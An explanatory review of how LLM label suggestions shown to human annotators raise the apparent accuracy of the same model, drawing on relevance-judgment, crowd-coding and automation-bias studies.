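# Why LLM-assisted labels inflate measured model performance

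## How models are scored against labels, and how a model can enter the labels

Researchers score an automatic system by how closely its answers match a set of reference labels, which many papers call ground truth or gold labels. For a model that sorts social media posts into hateful and harmless, the labels record what people decided about each post; for a search engine, they record which documents people found relevant to each query. The people who write reference labels now often look at labels from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before they decide. Part of the match then comes from the model's influence on those people, so measured performance can rise even though the model has not changed.

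The people who label items, usually called annotators, produce independent labels when they have not seen any model's output for the item. If they first see a model's label for it, called a suggestion, their labels are assisted. Annotators may be trained specialists or crowd workers, whom researchers hire online by the task. Because one crowd worker's answer is noisy, researchers commonly collect several and take a majority vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked five workers about each quote from a set of community conversations, and a quote got a label such as "vaccine hesitancy" if at least three of them ticked it. Reference labels formed by such a vote among independent workers are called a crowd baseline.

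### Precision, recall and agreement

An early trial with an LLM supplies numbers for the standard measures. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 1,000 pairs of a search topic and a document, and asked whether the document was relevant to the topic. Trained assessors had already judged every pair for TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two sets of answers lined up like this:

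| | Assessors: relevant | Assessors: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: relevant | 237 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5: not relevant | 263 | 452 |

A true positive is an item that has the label in both the model's output and the reference, such as the 237 documents that GPT-3.5 and the assessors both marked relevant. A false positive has the label only in the model's output (48 documents), and a false negative only in the reference (263). Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are also in the reference (237 of 285, or 0.83). Recall is the share of the reference's positive labels that are also in the model's output (237 of 500, or 0.47). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.60 here. It is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average, which would be 0.65.

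F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement. Half of these documents were relevant, so a model that marked all 1,000 relevant without reading them would have an F1 of 0.67 and score higher than GPT-3.5. Chance-corrected agreement removes that advantage. Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two labellers, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what the two would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. The model that marks everything relevant gets a kappa of zero. GPT-3.5 and the assessors agreed on 68.9% of the pairs, and chance would have given 50%, so their kappa is 0.189 ÷ 0.5, or 0.38.

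Krippendorff's alpha is instead one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If pairs of annotators disagree on 10% of items and would disagree on 40% by chance, alpha is 0.75. It can be calculated for any number of annotators and with missing answers, which makes it suitable for crowd work. Researchers use both coefficients to compare people with each other and with a model, and they usually read a high value as a sign that the labels are reliable.

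Two further measures compare whole evaluations. Error reduction is the percentage drop in a model's apparent errors when assisted labels replace independent ones. A model with 40 errors against independent labels and 30 against assisted ones has an error reduction of 25%. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If two rankings of three systems disagree on one pair, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

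### Why scoring assumes independent labels

If we treated GPT-3.5's answers as the reference and graded the assessors against them, precision and recall would swap, and F1 and kappa would stay the same. These scores therefore can't show which set of answers to believe. Soboroff (2024) argues more generally in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that this kind of evaluation measures a system against its answer key, not against the world, and that no system can outperform the key.

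Reference labels get their authority from how people arrived at them. When an annotator and a model independently reach the same answer, the most likely reason is something in the text, though both may share a misconception. If the annotator read the model's answer first, that answer may have influenced theirs, and the match counts the same toward the score either way.

Evaluation is circular when the system under test, or a closely related one, helped to produce the reference labels. Dietz gives a deliberately silly example in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-based ranking formula, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was a perfect search engine. Faggioli and colleagues warned that circularity would inflate the scores of the model behind the labels and might penalise systems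 built on different principles. They also defended the use of model labels on the grounds that the labelling model may be too expensive to run as a search engine, or may have information that the systems under test lack. Soboroff too accepts that labels from a better-informed model can be a useful yardstick. That defence does little for a researcher who wants to measure how well an LLM performs a task but scores it against labels based on the same LLM's suggestions.

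### Routes by which a model enters the labels

Faggioli and colleagues placed the divisions of labour between humans and LLMs on a spectrum with four regions: human judgment, AI assistance, human verification and full automation. They designed it for search evaluation, but it fits other labelling tasks reasonably well. At the human end, annotators may have help from keyword highlighting or sorted documents, but not from an LLM. Under AI assistance, an LLM might summarise each document for the annotator, who sees no suggested label but judges text that the LLM wrote.

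A model can also enter the labels as a filter, by choosing which items people see and then judge unaided. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) used such a filter at TREC in 2024, as described in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the candidate passages for each topic, the organisers dropped those it graded irrelevant, and NIST's assessors judged the rest without seeing its grades. The filter cut the pool from an average of 305 passages per topic to 188. The assessors' labels were independent of the model, but the dropped passages count as irrelevant solely because of GPT-4o's grades. Scoring those same grades against the resulting labels would give perfect recall, because nobody checked whether any of the dropped passages were relevant.

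When the model's suggestion is shown as text, people see every item and enter each answer themselves, but only after reading the model's answer. One version of the task that Schroeder and colleagues built showed the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of labels after each quote. Another version disclosed that the tags came from AI. The risk here is anchoring, where people's judgements shift towards a value they have already seen.

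A pre-filled answer goes further, because the model's label is already in the form. The annotator's task becomes post-editing, which means correcting a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, and in many interfaces doing nothing counts as agreeing. Designers can make agreement require some effort. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) put a marker beside every pre-filled line, and reviewers had to delete the marker to approve the line. In TREC's post-editing arm, assessors received the passages in batches sorted by GPT-4o's grade and were told what that grade was. The model had also already filtered out about 41% of the pool.

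Less human judgement goes into the labels when a model flags some for correction and people look only at those. The model may flag existing labels that differ from its own. Faggioli and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which two models label everything and a person decides where they differ. Nobody checks the labels on which the models agree. Faggioli and colleagues note that this agreement is weak reassurance, because many LLMs learned from very similar web text and may make the same mistakes.

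In the most automated case, a model does all the labeling. At TREC 2024, GPT-4o graded all 301 topics, while assessors completed 27 in the fully manual arm. Models and people can also share the labeling. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's predictions to guide what people annotate, then uses the people's labels to correct the model's predictions for everything else.

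One more route has no fixed place on the spectrum, because the researcher does not know about it. Annotators can consult a chatbot unasked. A worker may judge some items honestly and paste in a model's answer for the rest, or paste in all of them, so that labels which look independent are partly or wholly the model's. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, an early study of the problem, gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform a summarisation task and estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of them had used an LLM. In a survey that ran from August 2025 to March 2026, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, heard from 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 of them had noticed LLM-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience the share was 60%, which suggests that some of the others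 had missed it. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey.)

Both figures are for written answers, so they should not be read as rates for labelling. LLM use may still be harder to detect in labelling. Researchers in the survey caught it mainly through writing style and implausible speed, and multiple-choice answers have no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about detection software, which needs written text and so cannot check multiple-choice answers.

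### From the Penn Treebank to language models

Post-editing is much older than LLMs, and experimental evidence supported its use when it entered language research. The Penn Treebank contains more than 4.5 million words of American English, each with a part-of-speech tag such as "plural noun". *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) reports that a program called PARTS assigned the tags and people corrected them. Before choosing this method, the team compared it with tagging by hand. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts from scratch and then corrected the program's output on four others.

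Correcting machine-assigned tags took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, compared with 44 for tagging by hand. Annotators disagreed with one another on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand, and their error rates against a benchmark were 4.0% and 5.4%. The gain in speed is hard to doubt, but the other two results deserve more caution than they seem to have received. Marcus and colleagues gave the annotators fifteen hours of training in correcting and six in tagging, and everyone did the tagging first. People who start from the same machine output are also more likely to agree with one another. The benchmark came from the Brown Corpus, an older tagged collection on which the tagger, PARTS, had been trained. The team corrected the benchmark by hand, but it was still not independent of the tagger.

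Other projects adopted the method anyway. Berzak and colleagues name German, French and Arabic treebanks among those that began from automatic output, and trace the justification for the practice to the Penn experiment. More than twenty years after that experiment, they ran their own tests and found that parsers scored higher on labels that people had corrected from parser output.

For most of that period, post-editing suited only tasks for which people had already labelled a collection of text, because a tagger like PARTS had to be trained on such text before it could suggest labels. An LLM needs only written instructions and perhaps a few examples. Faggioli and colleagues paid about one cent per LLM relevance judgment in early 2023, and cite a cost of 25 cents for a human judgment on a task of similar scope. Microsoft's Bing began using LLMs alongside expert labellers for most of its offline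 measurements in late 2022, according to a statement by its researchers that Upadhyay and colleagues quote. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes LLMs as rapidly becoming standard annotation tools across scientific disciplines. Having a person review the model's labels is an obvious precaution, but it turns the work into post-editing again, now for almost any task that someone can put into words.

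### How this differs from training-data contamination

Benchmark contamination, a better-known problem, also inflates test scores. It occurs when information about the answers reaches the model, typically because the test questions were in its training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the answer key before the exam, and distinguishes five types. A model may have trained on the test items themselves, on the documents used to write them, on later reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on so many similar items that it recognises the pattern. It may also find the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web.

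In all five cases, information about the answers reaches the model. With LLM-assisted labels, information from the model reaches the answer key instead. In the student comparison, this is like an examiner reading the student's paper before writing the key, even though the student never saw the answers.

The usual defences against contamination do not stop labels from favouring a model whose suggestions the annotators saw. This can happen even when the test set is new, private and absent from every training corpus. For TREC 2024, the organisers drew fresh topics from Bing's search logs close to the submission deadline, to limit the chance that a commercial LLM had been trained on them. In the post-editing arm, assessors could then see GPT-4o's grades while they judged passages for some of those topics.

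## An experiment with and without model suggestions

To measure how much suggestions raise a score, researchers need comparable people to label the same items with and without them. Schroeder and colleagues did this in an experiment whose hypotheses they registered in advance. Five crowd workers labelled each quote without help, and other groups of five labelled the same quotes with a model's labels on the screen. GPT-4's mean F1 was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same.

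### The conversations and their codebooks

The quotes came from two series of community conversations. In New York in 2022, the city's health department, its Public Health Corps and the non-profit Cortico organised 28 small-group dialogues about resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Boston in 2021, residents met before the mayoral election to discuss problems in marginalised communities, in a series called Real Talk for Change. The team sampled 200 quotes from each series. The quotes averaged 592 characters, or roughly a hundred words.

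Community partners had already drawn up a codebook for each series, which lists labels and their definitions. New York's has 20 labels under seven themes. An annotator can use the labels under "External motivations", for instance, to mark employers, health care providers, or family and friends as factors in a speaker's health decisions. Boston's has 41 labels under nine themes, including housing affordability and street violence. A quote can have several labels or none.

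Many of these labels leave room for judgement, and one or two probably leave more than was intended. New York's codebook lists "Reducing barriers" as one of the positive roles of community organisations, but defines it as any mention of a barrier or struggle in carrying out a health decision. The example it gives is a speaker who felt that a doctor hadn't listened. An annotator who followed the label's name would tick different quotes from one who followed the definition.

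Before the main experiment, 15 workers labelled the same 19 New York quotes, and 20 workers labelled the same 20 Boston quotes. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low to medium, depending on the label. The team found this unsurprising for such a subjective task, but it means the independent labels were noisy.

### One control and three forms of suggestion

The suggestions came from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that Meta lets anyone download. Each model received a quote and the codebook, without labelled examples, and returned a list of labels. The team deleted the few labels the models had made up. One of these, "Government" as an external motivation, appeared three times in the New York output, and the team noted that the theme came up often in the conversations.

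The control group saw only the quote and the answer boxes. The two text versions, one of which disclosed that the suggestions came from AI, left annotators to find and tick each box themselves. In the pre-highlighted version, the interface coloured the suggested labels among the answer options. The instructions in the text versions asked people to read the suggestions and told them that they could use them as help. Not every combination of model, format and city had its own group. The seven groups were these:

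| Quotes | Suggestions | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None (control) | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, text | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, text with AI disclosed | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, pre-highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, text | 91.1 |
| Boston | None (control) | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, text | 84.4 |

The annotators came from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research. They lived in the US or UK, spoke English as a first language and had attended at least some college. Each person earned $12 an hour, worked in only one group and received 20 quotes, plus two questions that checked basic understanding.

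With seven groups, 200 quotes and five annotators per quote, the experiment needed 7,000 annotations, or 350 people annotating 20 quotes each. Schroeder and colleagues report 350 annotators in the abstract of the published version. Their preprint, the source of the other figures here, reports 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The difference may be due to people who took over unfinished tasks or took part only in the preliminary exercise.

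### Slower work and greater confidence

Every assisted group took longer than its control, by between 12 and 37 seconds per quote, although the team had expected suggestions to speed people up. Assisted annotators also had to answer an extra question rating the suggestions, which took up some, and perhaps all, of the added time. The result therefore doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, but it also doesn't support the usual reason for using them, which is to save time.

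Annotators liked the suggestions, rating them an average of 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful or accurate overall). Ratings did not differ notably between the two models or among the three formats.

After the task, people rated four things from 1 to 5: how well they had understood the task, how confident they were in their answers, how well they understood the community's concerns, and how well they could explain them. In New York the assisted groups gave higher ratings than the control, with small to medium effects. In Boston three of the four ratings rose.

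Assistance made no significant difference to performance on the check questions, which annotators failed 11.6% of the time across all groups. The team took this as basic reassurance that people were still reading the quotes, but it is fairly weak evidence because the checks used quotes on which almost everyone in the preliminary exercise had agreed (13 or 14 of 15 people in New York). An annotator could pass these checks and still defer to the model on every ambiguous quote.

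Model suggestions can make annotators more confident even when the suggestions are doubtful. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 workers on Mechanical Turk whether news articles leaned left, right or centre, first unaided and then with GPT-4's label and explanation. The workers became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference label. The reference labels were rough, since they classified publishers rather than individual articles. Even so, annotators' reports that suggestions helped them understand the material are weak evidence of the quality of their labels.

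### How many of the model's labels the crowd also gave

Schroeder and colleagues first measured overlap, the share of the model's labels for a quote that the crowd also gave. If A is the set of the model's labels and H is the set of the crowd's, the overlap is |A ∩ H| ÷ |A|. They averaged this over all quotes for which the model gave at least one label. For example, if GPT-4 gave a quote four labels and the crowd gave three of those plus two others, the overlap is 75%.

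Overlap is the model's precision, calculated for each quote with the crowd's labels as the reference. One sentence in the preprint's main text could be read as describing recall, the share of the crowd's labels that the model also gave, but the appendix is explicit that the measure is precision. This affects how to read the results, because overlap does not count anything that the crowd noticed and the model missed.

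The figures for New York also depend on how many of the five annotators must tick a label before it counts as the crowd's:

| Annotators required | GPT-4's labels, unassisted crowd | GPT-4's labels, crowd that saw them | Llama's labels, crowd that saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

With the usual majority of three, an unassisted crowd agreed with fewer than half of GPT-4's labels, while crowds that had seen those labels agreed with more than four-fifths of them. The ranges in the third column cover the three formats. At this threshold, disclosure and highlighting could each have changed the result by at most about six percentage points, so a plain line of text was enough to produce most of the effect.

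Requiring four votes or unanimity, to keep only labels that annotators really believed in, would not have helped here. Four out of five assisted annotators endorsed a larger share of GPT-4's labels than three out of five unassisted ones did. The relative effect was strongest under unanimity, where assistance more than tripled the overlap with GPT-4's labels, compared with roughly doubling it at three votes. Format also seems to have mattered more under unanimity, with pre-highlighted labels reaching the 38% at the top of the range.

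### The rise in F1

Overlap is imperfect evidence of inflation. It would also rise if suggestions led people to tick more boxes of every kind, because some extra ticks would match the model's labels. F1 is harder to raise this way, because every crowd label that the model didn't give lowers its recall. The team calculated F1 for each of the 20 New York labels across the 200 quotes, with a majority of three as the reference, and averaged the 20 scores. For the assisted labels, they used the groups that saw plain text suggestions and scored each model against the crowd that had seen that model's output.

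| Label (times the unassisted crowd gave it) | GPT-4, independent | GPT-4, assisted | Llama, independent | Llama, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Health Education & Support (13) | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Trust, Rapport & Relationships (10) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Reducing barriers (6) | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Stress, Fear & Uncertainty (50) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
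| Reflections on the conversation (9) | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future (15) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

GPT-4's F1 rose most on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 against independent labels to 0.76 against assisted labels. The first score would lead most researchers to conclude that the model can't do this part of the task, while the second looks respectable. The team suggests that GPT-4 may have applied a different concept of health education from the crowd's, and that annotators who saw its suggestions moved towards its concept. "Trust, Rapport & Relationships" showed a similar rise.

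GPT-4's score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" didn't change when annotators saw its suggestions. GPT-4 already agreed fairly well with the unassisted crowd on this label. Llama started lower and did gain, so suggestions could still influence how annotators applied the label. Both models' scores for "Reflections on the conversation" stayed low even after annotators had seen the suggestions. Annotators did reject some suggestions, and an assisted F1 of 0.79 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement.

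Rare labels do not explain the result, although the mean gives the same weight to a label that the crowd used four times as to one that it used fifty times, and one or two quotes can change a rare label's F1 considerably. If each label is weighted by its frequency in the unassisted crowd's answers, GPT-4's mean rises from about 0.52 to 0.80, an increase of 0.28 compared with 0.32 under equal weighting. GPT-4's score rose on 19 of the 20 labels and Llama's on all 20.

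The team also scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's own labels and got a mean F1 of 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. People who had read GPT-4's suggestions produced labels even closer to GPT-4's than Llama's were.

### A different answer about vaccine decisions

The New York codebook exists because community partners wanted to know what had influenced people's health decisions, and the simplest way to find out is to count the labels. Among the three intrinsic motivations, the unassisted crowd marked "Not wanting to get the virus" in 21 quotes, "Getting back to normal" in 16 and "Basing decisions on data" in 4. The group that saw GPT-4's text suggestions marked "Basing decisions on data" in 19 quotes, which tied it for second place with "Getting back to normal".

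An official who read the first count would probably treat data as a marginal concern for these residents. The second count, taken from the same people and the same words, would make it look like a common concern and might justify a campaign built around evidence. Checking the model's performance would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4's F1 on this label rose from 0.36 to 0.81 as the count changed. The experiment can't show which count is closer to what the speakers meant.

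### Limits of the experiment

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence. These workers had no known connection to either city's conversations, prepared by reading for at least three minutes, and were given a deliberately ambiguous task. Specialists or people from the communities might overrule the model more often. The team also notes that a different pay scheme could change how readily people approve suggestions.

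The low agreement among unassisted annotators makes the baseline harder to interpret. The design had only one unassisted crowd per city, and a second would have chosen somewhat different labels. Some of the gap between 0.47 and a perfect score must therefore come from noise in the crowd's labels rather than from GPT-4's errors. Suggestions could then raise F1 partly by making annotators more consistent, for instance by reminding them of labels they would have overlooked among 20 boxes.

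The comparison did not include an external standard, such as labels from experts who had settled their disagreements. No group saw random or deliberately wrong suggestions, which would have helped to distinguish cases where a suggestion was a useful reminder from cases where annotators simply deferred to it. The experiment establishes that the choice of reference labels can change a model's F1 by about 0.3, but not that the independent labels were right.

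The F1 figures come only from the New York quotes and the text format, and both models are now more than two years old. A stronger model might agree more with independent labels, leaving less room for F1 to rise, or annotators might find its suggestions harder to reject. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Experts and newer models

The closest test with experts, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), came a year earlier and supports the same conclusion. Four specialists in international policy assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labeled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked in the text. One specialist labeled each transcript with the suggestions and another labeled it without them. Transcripts averaged 44 paragraphs, and the specialists chose from a list of 20 topics.

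GPT-4's precision averaged 0.44 and its recall 0.58 against the specialists' unaided labels, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 against the labels they made with its suggestions. These averages correspond to F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.75, close to the crowd workers' results. Mean Cohen's kappa between specialist and model rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Agreement increased for all four specialists, but by very different amounts. One specialist's kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.84, and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62.

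Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference, but they calculated it by treating paragraphs as separate data points. The study had only four people and four transcripts, so the p-value overstates how far the result would generalise. The direction of the difference is still hard to dismiss, and expertise didn't prevent the effect.

Unlike the crowd workers, these specialists got faster, from 96 to 225 words a minute. (The average leaves out one of the four, who was delayed by interruptions.) They worked through transcripts of hour-long interviews, where a ready-made set of topics may save more effort than it does on a hundred-word quote.

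An earlier stage of the study suggests that a model can also affect which labels exist. Two of the specialists drew up a list of topics using GPT-4's list of 22, and the other two worked without it. The assisted pair mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and ended with 12, while the unassisted pair ended with 27. The list that all four agreed on included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the specialists defended firmly even though it took up little of the transcripts.

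Two later comparisons found little or no effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's judgements about the emotions in 40 short texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers kept the assisted procedure for the next 160 texts. Because the task is subjective, this result is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments, but a comparison with two people and 40 texts could easily miss a moderate effect.

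In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check with experts and a newer model. Two pathologists at a Taiwanese hospital corrected a draft in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had extracted details such as tumour stage and grade from 893 pathology reports. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the draft. Across 93 comparisons by annotator, organ and type of data, kappa was the same with and without the draft in 72, and the average difference was 0.015. Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the annotators.

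That conclusion is plausible for this kind of work. A pathology report often states the answer outright, and an expert who looks for the stage of a tumour will usually find it whatever the draft contains. But the check has two weaknesses. The same two pathologists labelled the same reports with and without the draft, so they may have remembered some of it, and both co-authored the system being tested. The result may not hold for vaccine attitudes or policy themes, where the text seldom states the label.

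Some projects have responded by showing annotators model output only after they have made a first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study of what texts reveal about their speakers, does this and cites both Choi's and Schroeder's experiments as the reason. *SciPaths* (2026) provides a little evidence about this order from a pilot in which experts broke scientific papers down into the earlier contributions that had made them possible. Experts with access to an LLM used it only after reading the paper and drafting their own answer. Agreement was similar between assisted and unassisted pairs, at 69–78% for identifying the contributions. However, only two annotators worked without a model, and the pilot compared the experts' answers with one another's, not with the models', so their final answers may still have moved towards the models' after the first draft.

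## Why annotators accept what the model suggests

Suppose an annotator reads a resident's remark about vaccines and finds the tag "Basing decisions on data" already suggested below it. Judging whether that tag fits is easier than deciding which of 20 tags fit. The suggestion can also affect the annotator's decision in several ways.

Annotators may anchor on the model's suggestion, starting from it and adjusting too little. Their answers should then move part of the way towards any suggestion, right or wrong, whoever made it. They may also accept suggestions to save effort, since approving a label is less work than looking for a better one. In that case, they should make fewer corrections when each correction takes more effort, and they should examine the item less closely. They may have come to trust the model because its earlier suggestions were good, in which case acceptance should rise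 after a run of good suggestions and fall after bad ones. Or the suggested label may be right, and the annotator had overlooked it. Annotators should then accept good suggestions far more often than bad ones, and their labels should improve.

Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, whether to save effort or out of misplaced trust. Many studies do not separate it clearly from anchoring, and an annotator could be influenced by saved effort, misplaced trust and anchoring at once.

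### Checking an AI's reading of emission tables

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested effort and trust in one experiment with 2,784 crowd workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave one figure "according to the AI", and the worker was asked whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these sentences themselves, modelling the errors on those LLMs make with such tables, and had expert labels for the right answers.

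The experiment randomly varied three things. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to reject it. The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the other seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong.

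Workers who had to type in corrections made fewer of them and accepted more of the AI's wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their labels were no worse overall. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though a regression with further controls found no significant difference.

Workers who had just seen three wrong figures treated the next seven much like workers who had seen three correct ones. The researchers suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or checked each table independently. The bonus didn't improve workers' accuracy, perhaps because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already doing their best.

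A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Nobody can assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, workers' prior trust in AI seems to have mattered more than anything they learned from the first three tables.

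The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how far the AI's figures moved people from the answers they would have given alone.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

If trust in AI were the main cause, a suggestion should lose most of its influence when people think a person made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from a colleague or an AI. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient.

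When the harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair one. The AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. For the lenient grade, the distance was 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, not a significant difference.

Most of the error therefore occurred even when the proposed mark was not labelled as coming from an AI. Anchoring could explain it, but the experiment had no group that graded without a proposed mark, so some of the error may reflect teachers' own views of what the work deserved. The AI label had a smaller effect, and only in one direction. This fits Schroeder and colleagues' finding that telling annotators where the tags came from changed little.

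### When the suggestion contains real information

In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators who labeled more than 10,000 texts rarely gave a wrong label but missed many right ones. An expert later decided the correct labels for a subset of the texts, chosen because it contained disagreements. Measured against the expert's decisions, the annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. Recall was probably higher on the easier texts outside the subset. One clue they missed was an Italian speaker's complaint that something did not look vegetarian, which the model had correctly taken as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

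In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output sometimes said it had shown them a finding they had missed, and about as often said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

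A German study gives more reason to think people can tell good suggestions from bad. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 social science students to label tweets as supporting government measures against the pandemic, opposing them, commenting neutrally or being unrelated. Seven students got no suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts, and seven saw suggestions from a version that also learned from their own answers. The suggested label was preselected, so students who agreed with it didn't have to click anything.

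Students who saw the first model's suggestions corrected many of them, changing 187 suggestions of "comment" and 101 of "support". Some of the errors were easy to spot, such as a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit, which the model had classed as a comment on government measures. The acceptance rate was 73% in the first round and 72% in the second, so there was no sign of growing trust. The researchers concluded that the students had remained critical.

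That conclusion is reasonable for obvious errors, but we can learn little about less obvious ones from the study's main test of accuracy. On 60 tweets with expert labels, students were right 71% of the time without suggestions and 91% of the time with the first model's. Those tweets were among the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels 97% of the time. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, its accuracy was only 68%. The students saw almost no wrong suggestions in the test, so we can't use it to estimate how often they would have accepted one.

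The researchers also removed a student who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. This is normal practice, but it excluded the clearest case of an annotator accepting suggestions to save effort. A project without such a check would have kept those labels.

### An effect that outlasted the suggestions

Suggestions may also teach annotators the model's way of applying a label. If so, the effect should continue after the suggestions stop, when annotators have nothing to approve. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence on this. Five medical experts and four experts in school teaching marked passages in which university students explained a diagnosis, either of a patient's disease or of a pupil's behavioural problems. They labelled each passage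 as one of four reasoning steps, such as proposing a hypothesis or evaluating evidence.

In each field, two experts never saw suggestions. The others saw a model's labels in some rounds and were told to accept only what they would have marked anyway. The next table shows how much more closely the assisted experts agreed with the model than the unassisted experts did, as a difference in Krippendorff's alpha.

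| Field | Before any suggestions | Rounds with suggestions | Two later rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.02 | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.07 and +0.04 |
| Teaching | +0.03 | +0.08 to +0.14 | +0.02 and 0.00 |

The instructions did not prevent the shift towards the model. After the suggestions stopped, some of the shift remained in medicine, but it faded in teaching. The medical result is consistent with experts having learned the model's habits, but it comes from comparing three people with two. The last round is also ambiguous because each expert had just received suggestions from a model trained on their own earlier labels. Afterwards, they agreed with those personal models slightly less than the unassisted experts did.

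Schulz and colleagues called the bias negligible because assisted and unassisted experts agreed with each other about as well as two unassisted experts did. That level of agreement may be good enough for training data, but it is less reassuring if the labels will be used to score the model that suggested them, since a gain of 0.1 in alpha could easily exceed the difference between two competing systems.

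### Experts and wrong suggestions

These experts saw whatever their model produced. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) controlled which suggestions were wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a suggested category from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

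| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

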